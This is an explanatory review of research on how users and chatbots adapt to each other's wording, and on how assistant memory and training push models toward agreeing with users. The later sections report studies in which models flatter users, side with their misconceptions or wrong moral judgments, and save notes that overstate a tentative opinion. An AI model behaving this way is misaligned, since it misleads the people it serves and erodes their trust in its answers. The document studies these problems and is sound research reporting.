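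Successful games took 6.4 rounds on average with a person and 8.4 with GPT-4o. Whether participants thought their partner was a person or an AI made no significant difference. Games with GPT-4o took 8.5 rounds when they thought it was an AI and 8.3 when they thought it was human. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when they played with GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the model adapting to them more than a person would, so they left the adapting to it. If so, an assistant that adapts to its user may lead the user to adapt less.

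With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the label, and an earlier abstract of *Human Alignment* reported that beliefs about the partner did matter. Still, the result is compatible with the older experiments on beliefs, because people have only the label to go on when a script gives every answer, whereas in the word game they could watch what the partner did. Jones and colleagues also report a case where belief didn't help much. Of the people who played with the humanlike version of GPT-5, 59% took it for a person, yet the mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs. Ruth knows that she is talking to an AI, but what she has learned about its abilities probably affects her choice of words more than knowing that it is an AI.

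### Can a private vocabulary arise with an assistant?

People develop a private vocabulary with each other without planning to. When a name works once, both partners keep it and shorten it, and outsiders may not understand the result. The naming games suggest that this rarely happened between people and the general-purpose models of 2025. A lack of memory can't be the main reason, because the models had access to the conversation. So a longer memory will not by itself make an assistant use what it remembers the way a human partner would.

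Training may teach models to form shorter, consistent names. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports this result in models that were rewarded for getting their meaning across and penalized for longer messages. Models trained for success alone reused their earlier words but repeated whole messages without shortening them. Human listeners took longer to respond to speakers whose wording kept changing. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Zeng and colleagues tried a similar approach in a game without pictures. Their trained models shortened messages by up to 26%, while ordinary models did not develop concise names on their own. An assistant's maker could therefore encourage private vocabularies, and newer models may already be better at forming them.

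Ruth also has a simpler option than the players in these games. She can save a custom instruction telling the assistant that "the 5 a.m. problem" means night-shift workers who have no bus. The assistant can then use the phrase in later conversations, and nobody else's assistant will. This would be a private vocabulary in the ordinary sense, though Ruth would have set the terms alone and only the assistant would have adapted. None of the games tested this, and none lasted longer than a session. The games in which people and GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 had to name things also relied on pictures, which the two sides may see differently. That is much less of a problem when they are discussing a car charge and have the same documents.

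Vocabulary that Ruth and the assistant develop without such an instruction would be stronger evidence of a pact. One sign would be a phrase that neither used in January, that got shorter after they had used it successfully, and that the assistant doesn't use when someone else asks about the charge.

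## Who adapts to whose style in chatbot conversations

An assistant can match its user's general style even if the two never settle on a shared name for anything. Researchers have looked for this matching in large collections of chats, mostly by counting function words. Within a single conversation, the assistant usually matches the user more than the user matches the assistant, most strongly in its first reply. Users seem to adapt a little too, though the evidence for that is weaker. The apparent size of the imbalance depends a good deal on how matching is measured.

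### Why a model picks up its user's style

A language model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, and everything in the conversation so far affects which word is likely to come next. If Ruth has written three blunt lines in a row, a blunt reply becomes more likely.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, trace chatbots' tendency to match a user's style to pretraining, when a model learns to continue ordinary documents. Many documents have a single author with a fairly consistent style, so a model predicts better if it continues in the style of the text it is given. Companies then use instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow instructions and give useful answers. This encourages the model to bring in new information, which may weaken the influence of the user's wording.

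To test this, the three researchers took sixteen models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, eight of them only pretrained and eight also instruction-tuned. No users took part. Instead, the models joined existing dialogues drawn from everyday conversations for learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. Each model read at least the first five turns, then replaced one speaker by writing every second turn from the sixth onward. The researchers could compare each reply with what the original speaker had said at that point and with a random turn from another conversation.

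For message length and function words they used the language style matching score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two speakers' values on some feature. If articles make up 4% of Ruth's words and 6% of the assistant's, the score is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The score is 1 when the values are equal and 0 when only one speaker uses articles. Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the score, so it measures how alike two texts are but cannot show which speaker adapted. This was not a problem in this experiment, because the other speaker's words were fixed and only the model could adapt.

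These are the results for the everyday conversations, with the range across the eight models of each kind:

| Who wrote the reply | Function-word score | Words that were not in the previous turn | Overlap in names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original speaker | 0.54 | 76% | 1.5% |
| Someone in a random other conversation | 0.50 | 79% | 0.1% |
| Pretrained models | 0.57 to 0.58 | 66 to 69% | 1.4 to 2.2% |
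| Instruction-tuned models | 0.49 to 0.57 | 70 to 76% | 3.7 to 6.7% |

The pretrained models matched the previous turn more closely than people had. Most instruction-tuned models were closer to the human level, and some fell below it, except in repeating names, which they did far more often than people. Across all three collections, the models' function-word scores were higher than those of random turns in 44 of 48 comparisons. Larger models matched slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant.

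Some of the difference between the pretrained and instruction-tuned models has little to do with the partner's style. Two texts count as a match on quantifiers, such as "some" or "many", if neither contains any. Blevins and colleagues found that the largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous turn had one, which probably raised its score. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the original speaker in 47% of turns, which lowered its score.

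On most measures, a model's first turn also resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing more than those of the other speaker, as the real person's turn did. In an ordinary chat, the earlier turns on the assistant's side are its own replies, so its initial style is likely to persist even as it adapts to the user's.

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) reanalysed the replies to the everyday conversations by breaking each sentence into grammar rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Instruction-tuned models' replies reused 19 to 26% of the rules in the previous turn, compared with 14 to 17% for pretrained models. This need not contradict the finding that instruction tuning reduces matching, because the instruction-tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, and such replies overlap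 more with any text, including human turns from unrelated conversations.

Eberstadt compared replies containing the same number of grammar rules and found that the odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower for instruction-tuned models than for pretrained ones. In this comparison, five of the eight instruction-tuned models still reused somewhat more grammar than people did, and the other three showed no detectable difference from people. So Ruth may find many of her own constructions in the assistant's answers partly because the answers contain so many.

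### How often each side echoes the other

Replacing turns in old dialogues can't show how users respond to a model, since nobody is there to respond. Blevins later studied both sides in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and each conversation in the sample had two to ten exchanges. Because the style matching score treats both sides alike, Blevins used the turn-by-turn measure mentioned earlier, which scores each side separately:

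$$P(\text{reply has the feature} \mid \text{message has it}) - P(\text{reply has the feature})$$

Suppose Ruth and the assistant have 100 exchanges. The assistant uses a negation, such as "not" or "never", in 50 of its replies. Ruth uses one in 20 of her messages, and 14 of those 20 get a reply with a negation in it. The assistant's score is 14/20 − 50/100, or 0.20. A score of zero would mean that Ruth's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the assistant used negations less often after she had used one. Ruth's score is calculated the same way, from the assistant's messages and her replies to them.

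Blevins applied it to nine classes of function words and to the 100 most common nouns that have synonyms, so that using one of these nouns reflects some choice of words. For comparison, Blevins used two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats.

| Who is replying | Function words, average | Nouns, average | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
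| ChatGPT to a user | .068 | .442 | .213 |
| A user to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 | .081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 | −.005 |
| People in support chats | .020 to .022 | .103 to .104 | .011 to .012 |

On average, ChatGPT echoed users' function words about twice as much as users echoed ChatGPT's, and their nouns about three times as much. Users echoed ChatGPT roughly as much as people echo each other. Blevins suspects that this is because ChatGPT is fluent, since much accommodation is unconscious and may work as usual once a partner's language is coherent enough. Negation was the exception, because users echoed ChatGPT's negations while the human pairs showed no significant matching on them. Negation also accounts for a good part of the function-word gap between ChatGPT and users. Without it, the averages would be about .050 for ChatGPT and .029 for users.

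The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages studied: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. In each language, ChatGPT's function-word average was two to three times the users' average, and its noun average was three to four times theirs. The comparison with human pairs covered only English, so it isn't clear whether, say, Italian users treat ChatGPT as they would another Italian.

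Neither side's score changed consistently as conversations went on. Of 32 trend lines (two sides and two kinds of words in eight languages), ten were statistically significant, of which four rose and six fell. In Russian, both sides echoed each other's function words more over time, and in Portuguese both did so less.

### The user's own partner and a random one

In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong approached the problem differently. They selected 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, each with at least five exchanges, and asked whether people resemble the assistant they are talking to more than they resemble an assistant talking to somebody else. For each user message they did the following:

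1. They calculated what share of its words fell into each of ten classes, among them articles, negations, hedges such as "maybe", and several kinds of pronouns.
2. They compared this profile with that of the assistant's preceding message, which gave a similarity score.
3. They compared it in the same way with a random assistant message from a different conversation.
4. They took the difference between the two similarities. A positive difference means that the user is more like the assistant in this conversation than like GPT-4o in general.

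They then repeated all this with the roles reversed, comparing the assistant's messages with those of its own user and of a random user. The average difference was .068 on the assistant's side and .037 on the user's. (That Blevins also has .068 for ChatGPT is a coincidence, as the units are different.)

Some of the user's .037 may come from the assistant adapting to the user. If Ruth writes the same way throughout a conversation and the assistant copies her, her next message will resemble its last reply more than it resembles a random reply, even though she hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues therefore measured both sides in the same conversations and looked at how each difference developed.

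The assistant's adaptation to the user's style was largest in its first reply, at .171, then averaged .068 and stayed level for ten turns. The user's adaptation to the assistant grew by about .004 a turn. Since the assistant's side was no longer changing, Chen and colleagues attribute this growth to the users. It adds up to only about .034 over the ten turns, and it came entirely from first-person singular pronouns, such as "I" and "my", and second-person pronouns, such as "you". Articles, prepositions and the other word classes showed no significant growth.

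Chen and colleagues take the pronouns as a sign that users were changing how they present themselves, because simple priming should have affected articles and prepositions too. They accept that priming could also explain the result if socially important words have more effect.

The growth is fairly fragile, however. It was positive and significant in all ten random draws of comparison partners, but only marginally significant in an earlier version of the analysis, and not significant when the first of the ten turns was left out. It is also an average over very mixed conversations. Similarity to the assistant rose in 50.2% of them, so one couldn't predict from this whether Ruth would become more similar to the assistant during an afternoon's chat.

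### Why one trend is flat and the other rises

Both WildChat studies find that the assistant adapts more than the user and that its adaptation doesn't keep increasing. Users' scores are flat in one study and rise in the other, but both results can be true because Blevins measures how strongly people respond to each message, while Chen and colleagues measure how alike the two sides have become. If Ruth closed a tenth of the remaining gap between her style and the assistant's after every reply, her rate of adjustment would stay the same while a gap of 10 shrank to 9, then 8.1, then about 7.3.

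The studies also count pronouns differently. Blevins records only whether a message contains any personal pronoun. If Ruth writes "I" three times in one message and once in a later one of the same length, Blevins would record no change, but Chen and colleagues would record a fall. A study that pools all personal pronouns and ignores repetition could easily miss a small shift in how often people use two kinds of pronouns. The shift could also be missed in shorter conversations. Conversations in Blevins's English sample averaged six exchanges, and those with GPT-4o averaged about three times as many.

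### Shared topics and unequal messages

Two people who discuss the same thing will use similar words even if neither adapts to the other. This is most obvious with nouns. Someone who asks how to fix an error will get an answer with the word "error" in it, and much of the noun score of .442 must come from such overlap. Topic also affects function words, though less. Chen and colleagues drew their random partners from all conversations, regardless of topic, so their comparison doesn't remove this effect. On the user's side, the difference between own and random partners was about .055 in conversations about code or facts and .061 in creative writing, but only .018 in the large remaining group, which included brainstorming, casual talk, role-play and translation.

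A shared topic should also inflate the assistant's figures more than the user's, because an answer has to stick to the question, while the user's next question can be about anything. A fairer comparison would take the random partner from a conversation on the same subject. For Ruth, that could be the assistant's answers to Omar about the car charge.

The gradual change in users' pronouns is harder to attribute to topic. It was concentrated in that remaining group, where the growth was .008 per turn, and conversations about code showed none. Perhaps a technical task leaves people little freedom in how they refer to themselves and the assistant.

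Message length is a more serious problem for Blevins's measure than it may seem. In the GPT-4o conversations, the median user message was 18 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the median assistant message 271. A longer message is more likely to contain any given feature, such as a negation. In the invented example, the assistant used negations in 50 messages and Ruth in 20, and 14 of Ruth's 20 were followed by a reply with a negation. Suppose Ruth responds to the assistant just as strongly, so that she uses a negation in 14 of her replies to its 50 messages with negations. Her score is 14/50 − 20/100, or 0.08.

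The assistant and Ruth each match the other 14 times, where chance would produce 10, but the assistant scores 0.20 and Ruth 0.08 only because they use negations at different rates. So a score twice as high doesn't mean that the assistant adapts twice as much. For the same reason, ChatGPT's long messages tend to lower its users' scores, so users may respond to it more strongly than the similarity between their scores and those of human pairs suggests.

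Chen and colleagues avoid this by using shares of words, although shares are unstable in short messages. In an 18-word message, a single "you" makes up more than 5%. With this measure, the assistant's figure was still 1.8 times the user's. Both studies found more matching on the assistant's side despite using different measures, so the direction is fairly believable, but the ratio is much less certain.

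### Falling use of "I"

Users wrote fewer first-person pronouns as their conversations with GPT-4o went on, which brought them closer to its style, since it uses few. Chen and colleagues found a comparable fall in 500 telephone conversations between strangers from the Switchboard collection, so people may simply refer to themselves less once a conversation is under way. Both partners in a phone call do this, which is why it doesn't make them more alike, whereas GPT-4o's pronoun use stays the same and the user's moves toward it.

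The comparison with random partners should remove much of this effect. If Ruth's use of "I" falls toward GPT-4o's usual level, her messages become more similar both to random GPT-4o messages and to those in her own chat, so the difference between the two similarities need not grow. Chen and colleagues still think the general fall contributed to their result. The evidence for second-person pronouns is somewhat better, because their trend was larger and the telephone finding concerns only first-person pronouns.

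If users took on GPT-4o's default style, their messages would become more similar to random assistant messages over time. Chen and colleagues tracked that similarity for the ten classes together and found that it stayed flat over ten turns. There was no sign that users were drifting toward the model's general way of writing, the kind of change that would make Ruth and Omar write alike.

### Which people and which models

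Whether users treat ChatGPT like another person depends on which human conversations are used for comparison. In Blevins's two written collections, people echoed their partners. In the telephone calls, speakers' function words were less similar to their own partner's than to a random stranger's, by .031. Phone calls are full of listener responses such as "uh-huh". Typing and speaking differ so much that the contrast with GPT-4o can't be attributed to its being a machine. Chen and colleagues say a comparison with people who chat in writing is still needed.

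People may also address a machine differently from the start. Chen and colleagues cite a study of customer service in which people's first messages to language-model assistants were 14.5% less polite and 5.3% less grammatically fluent than those to human staff. Ruth's bluntness in January could partly have been her usual way of writing to machines rather than a response to the assistant's style.

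The models in these logs, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are all older than the assistants people use now. Chen and colleagues checked 499 conversations with GPT-3.5 and found that users again matched their own partner more closely than a random one, by a similar amount (.034). The growth was about the same size as with GPT-4o, but it was not statistically significant in this smaller sample. It is harder to guess how far the findings on the assistant's side apply to newer models, because the test of sixteen models showed that instruction tuning can change how much a model matches its context.

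Both studies also rely on WildChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares WildChat users with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and reports differences large enough that findings from WildChat may not hold for the average chatbot user. So the two studies' agreement, even with different samples and methods, doesn't show that the pattern holds for people outside WildChat.

### Giving users a friendly or a direct chatbot

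Logs can show that users and chatbots write alike, but an experimenter can fix the chatbot's style and test whether users adapt to it. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people in the United States to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot based on ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, used a warm and encouraging version, and the rest used a brief and businesslike one. Both versions gave directions for the same route.

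Derner and colleagues found no clear evidence that participants adapted to their chatbot's style. The friendly chatbot wrote more words per turn than the direct one, but the length of participants' messages did not differ significantly between the two groups. By one measure, participants' overall style was no closer to that of the version they had talked to, and those with the friendly version showed no clear sign of picking up its positive vocabulary. The friendly style did make participants more satisfied with the conversation, and an estimated 76% of those with the friendly version found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct version.

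Pronouns were again an exception. Participants who used more personal pronouns tended to have a chatbot that also used more of them (a correlation of about .31). Unlike the comparison between the two versions, this correlation can't show who adapted to whom, and the chatbot may well have been adapting to the participants.

The study took about ten minutes, and asking for directions leaves little room for style. The same is true of the conversations about code in WildChat, where users' pronouns didn't shift either. An experiment with an hour of open-ended talk would be a better test of the change that Chen and colleagues found, especially if the assistant's use of "you" varied at random.

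### Divergence in Chinese and across countries

In some conversations, the user and the chatbot become less alike in style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference paper on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that they converged in meaning in about 77% of cases but diverged in language in about 57%. It describes the adaptation as asymmetric and "AI-led".

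This fits reasonably well with Blevins's results for Chinese. Users' average for function words was only .016, the lowest of the eight languages, while their average for nouns was .144, slightly above the English average. Chinese users stayed on topic but picked up little of ChatGPT's style. Chinese was also the only clear case where noun matching declined over time, on both sides but especially on ChatGPT's.

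Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, studied conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They calculated the style matching score for 112 categories of words, including function words and emotional and social vocabulary. On average, the two sides became more alike as conversations went on. Convergence was significantly faster than average in 58 categories and significantly slower in 40. Chang and Wang call the 40 divergent, but they may still be converging. Grammatical categories were more common among the faster ones.

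Chang and Wang tested who was adapting by checking whether one side's use of a category predicted the other side's use in the next turn, beyond what the other side's own previous turn predicted. This test, called Granger causality, shows prediction rather than cause, and a change of topic can produce the same pattern. They tested groups of countries with high or low scores on six cultural dimensions separately. In every group, the model followed the user more often than the user followed the model. Users' language predicted the model's in 47 to 81% of categories, depending on the group, and the model's predicted the users' in 18 to 46%.

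The cultural differences are harder to interpret. In countries that score high on "indulgence", where people are relatively free to enjoy themselves, the models adapted in 81% of categories and the users in 46%. In countries with low scores, the figures were 52% and 19%. Chang and Wang see a reciprocal relationship, but these are percentages of tests that reached significance, and a larger group of participants makes significance easier to reach in both directions. Unless the groups were about equal in size, some of the apparent reciprocity may come from the number of conversations in each.

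Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Machine-Likeness Hypothesis*, argue that people start to write more like machines. They analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Users' and ChatGPT's messages were closer in perplexity than messages in simulated chats built from conversations between people, and the gap narrowed faster over turns when people weren't working on a task. This faster narrowing is consistent with the WildChat results, where users' pronoun use changed most in open-ended conversations. But the gap could also have narrowed because ChatGPT became less predictable as it adapted to its users, so this alone doesn't show that people were becoming more machine-like.

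## How memory moves an assistant toward its user's views

When a user opens a new chat, the assistant has only the notes that software saved from earlier ones, so any lasting movement toward the user's views depends on those notes. In tests with simulated users, models repeated a user's mistakes far more often when given such notes than when given the full conversation. The evidence from real users is more mixed. Memory profiles made some models more agreeable, but past chats brought a model's political explanations closer to users' views only when the model could infer those views.

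### From a remark to an answer

Suppose Ruth writes in March, "I'm probably against the charge, but I haven't seen the figures on night buses yet." The assistant replies that some towns exempt shift workers. Memory systems typically extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve them later and insert them into the model's input, as Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recalling Too Well*. For Ruth's remark, that could go as follows:

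1. A language model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping: "User opposes the congestion charge because it hurts night-shift workers."
2. The software stores this sentence separately from the conversation.
3. In June, Ruth asks whether the town should raise parking fees. The software searches her notes for anything related and finds this one. (Some systems skip the search and supply every note.)
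4. The software adds the note to the text that the model receives, usually in a list of things known about the user.
5. The model starts its answer with the burden on people who work at night.

The first step left out Ruth's "probably," her mention of the figures she was waiting for, and the assistant's point about exemptions, and the model can't recover them from the note. Ruth may also have seen the figures by June and changed her mind, in which case the assistant has moved toward an opinion she no longer holds.

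*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A simulated user insisted that throwing things away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The assistant noted this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the assistant told the client to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

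### Notes from real ChatGPT accounts

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what ChatGPT saves to memory. They examined chat histories that 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested from OpenAI and donated. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. The histories of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 stored memories, and the other 15 had none.

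Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these memories, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% on its own. Dash and colleagues identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few indirect ones. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also found that over 95% of memories were saved without an explicit request.

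About half of the memories (52%) recorded something psychological. Of these, 73% concerned desires, which include preferences and goals, and only 11% concerned beliefs, which include values and people's ideas about themselves. Beliefs therefore appeared in roughly 6% of all the memories. So ChatGPT was storing far more about what people wanted than about their opinions on an issue like a car charge.

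Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories were mostly faithful. On average, 84% of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. For the single message that had triggered the memory, the figure was 47%. Word overlap can't show whether a hedge survived, though, because "User opposes the charge" may consist almost entirely of Ruth's own words. A second check used GPT-4o as a judge, which rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." (Some of the low ratings arose because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded.)

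In health, Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. That change is closer to the loss of Ruth's "probably". Neither study measured how often a tentative opinion became a firm one.

### What the products store now

Both studies examined individual saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. In 2026, OpenAI switched to a background process that goes through many chats and keeps a summary up to date. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This might help with Ruth's outdated opinion, but only if she mentions in a chat that she has changed her mind.

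According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct the summary, but it is incomplete. ChatGPT may also list the sources behind a personalized answer, but not every factor that shaped it.

Claude now saves notes by topic during a chat, and users can read, edit or delete each topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as politics unless users choose to include them, and that those users see a notice each time it saves something of that kind. Anthropic lists ongoing work among the things Claude stores by default. For most people a car charge is a political subject, but for Ruth it is also work, so it is hard to predict whether Claude would save her opinion.

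According to Google, Gemini checks for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help with the answer. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how users can also type in facts for it to save.

### Why training favours agreement

A model could use a note about Ruth's opinion to pick out counterarguments she hasn't heard, just as easily as to agree with her. One reason models lean toward agreement is that companies train them partly on human approval. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. If people prefer agreeable answers even slightly, many rounds of training will make the model more agreeable.

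People seem to prefer sycophantic answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a paper in *Science* in which users rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Because the change came from training, it affected all users, whether or not ChatGPT knew anything about them. Memory also gives the model information about what a particular user would like to hear.

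### Two weeks of chats from 38 people

Jain and colleagues tested how much difference such information makes, using the two weeks of chats they had collected from 38 students at American colleges. Each student used GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant, in one continuous conversation, and sent about 90 queries on average.

To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided, in each case, that the person asking was in the wrong. They rewrote each conflict as a request for advice ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" and gave it to five models. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 81.5% of the time.

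Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of context: unrelated synthetic chats, a participant's own chats, and a memory profile that a model had generated from those chats. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Unrelated chats | Participant's own chats | Memory profile |
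|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no rise reported | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full chats it was based on. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the user. How well a model understood the participant's personality made no significant difference.

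The effect of the unrelated chats is even harder to explain, because they consisted of factual questions and writing tasks and contained nothing about the participant. The study didn't test why they had an effect. The model may become more accommodating because it continues the pattern of earlier turns, in which the assistant did what it was asked. Long inputs can also make a model less reliable. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated chats, which the researchers then excluded.

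For GPT 4.1 Mini, the participants' own chats raised agreement no more than other people's unrelated chats did, so the rise is weak evidence that the model adapted to the user. Someone who compared only an empty chat with a long one could easily mistake this general effect for convergence.

Perspective sycophancy is more relevant to whether the assistant adopts Ruth's view of the charge. Jain and colleagues measured it with the political explanations mentioned earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini described one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation was to their own views. On average, they rated the explanations written with their chats as context no closer than those written without them.

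Participants had also rated how accurately each model described their politics from the chats. Claude's description was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of them, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. Explanations written with access to the chats scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the model's description was very accurate than when the model declined to guess.

That difference is modest, and adaptation may not explain all of it. Participants whom a model described well might have found its explanations closer to their views even if it hadn't seen their chats, and the analysis had no separate term for this. The study also didn't test memory profiles on political topics, so it is unknown whether the profiles that made Gemini so much more agreeable would also have changed the slant of its political answers.

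### How a correction gets lost

Writer, a company that provides AI to businesses, reported in *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) that memory increased sycophancy 25-fold in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure comes from Bensal and colleagues at Writer.

The study simulated conversations around 598 questions about science, medicine and morality. In each, a user expressed a misconception, or a moral norm that would justify the wrong choice, and an assistant responded. A model then received the original question with either the full conversation or notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. The study measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

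On the moral questions, Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% with notes from Mem0. This is the sharpest increase that Bensal and colleagues highlight, though the ratio is so large partly because the first rate is so low. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2% with Mem0, but only to 18.1% with Zep. On science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 had firm knowledge to rely on, its rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of sycophancy from memory, reports larger losses on objective facts. Adding Mem0 lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points in four comparisons, in one case from 74% to 63%.

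Bensal and colleagues also varied how the simulated conversation went. With Mem0, models switched on 43.7% of the moral questions when the assistant had supported the user's view, and on 42.1% when it had pushed back. The assistant's objection made almost no difference because Mem0 takes its notes mainly from what the user writes. When the user accepted the objection, the rate fell to 6.9%. Zep keeps more of what the assistant says, and with it the objection alone lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

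In Ruth's case, the assistant's remark about exemptions would probably be lost unless she replied with something like "Fair point, that would change my mind."

Jain and colleagues left open whether the harm comes from the notes or from the instructions around them, and a further comparison helps answer this. On the moral questions, models switched 31.2% of the time with notes presented as memories. The rate fell to 21.4% when the full conversation replaced the notes but was still presented as memories, and to 20.0% when the notes were kept but presented as an earlier chat. Both the content and the presentation matter, and calling something a memory seems to give it extra weight.

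A user may not notice any of this. Researchers at Writer also gave financial questions to models that could look up a profile of the analyst they were working for, and the profile contradicted the correct answer. When the models looked up the profile, as they would with a real memory system, most gave wrong answers with almost no sign of a conflict.

### Notes that overstate a claim, and the newest models

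Mao and colleagues studied assistants that choose what to save in their notes. They ran 1,600 tasks with sixteen models on two open-source assistant programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a simulated user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. The failure rate is an average across four kinds of error in the answers, such as siding with the claim or treating it as fact.

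The failure rate was 68.1% when the assistant had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. In the second case, the new chat contained no trace of the claim, but models sometimes arrive at the same view by themselves. Only the difference of 32.5 percentage points can therefore count as an effect of memory, and even that may be partly due to the kinds of claims that assistants save. The difference shrinks to 28.4 points when saved and unsaved claims are compared within the same task.

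In 38.8% of the runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording it as a stable preference or a background fact. In 25%, the note left out that the claim came from the user. Later answers agreed with the claim most often when the note had given it more authority.

How the user presented a claim strongly affected whether the assistant saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims presented as a signed note, but only 23% of those presented as a personal opinion. OpenClaw saved 7% of the opinions. An assistant may therefore save no note of a passing remark from Ruth, but if it does save one, the note may make the remark sound like a firm belief.

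The newest models did much better. GPT-6 Sol failed 15% of the time with Hermes-Agent and 13% with OpenClaw, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's latest model improved by similar amounts, while GLM-5.3 improved greatly with one program and not at all with the other. Across the latest generation of four model families, the failure rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one, down from 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. Mao and colleagues emphasize that a saved claim now more than doubles the failure rate, where it used to multiply it by 1.6. But the ratio rose mostly because the rate without a saved claim fell so far. In percentage points, the effect of a saved claim shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.

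None of these experiments used the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Jain and colleagues point out that companies don't offer those features through the interfaces researchers use, so they had to build a simple substitute. The experiments of Mao and of Bensal also left only a few minutes between a remark and a later question, while Ruth asked about parking weeks after her remark.

### When the model's own position shifts

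Accumulated text can also change the position a model takes when asked directly. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their view on a question, had them complete a task, and then asked again. They call the answers "stated beliefs" because an answer doesn't establish what, if anything, the model believes internally.

After ten rounds of debate with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9% of the time. The researchers also had the models choose between actions that implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. These choices shifted too, and under persuasion they kept shifting after the stated positions had mostly settled. But few users would argue against their assistant for ten rounds, as the opposing model did here.

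The reading experiments are closer to ordinary use. Models read long political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its position 27.2% of the time and GPT-5 13.5%. Models changed position less often when they searched for material themselves, at 1.7% for GPT-5 and around 10% for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the smaller figures may reflect ordinary variation in a model's answers.

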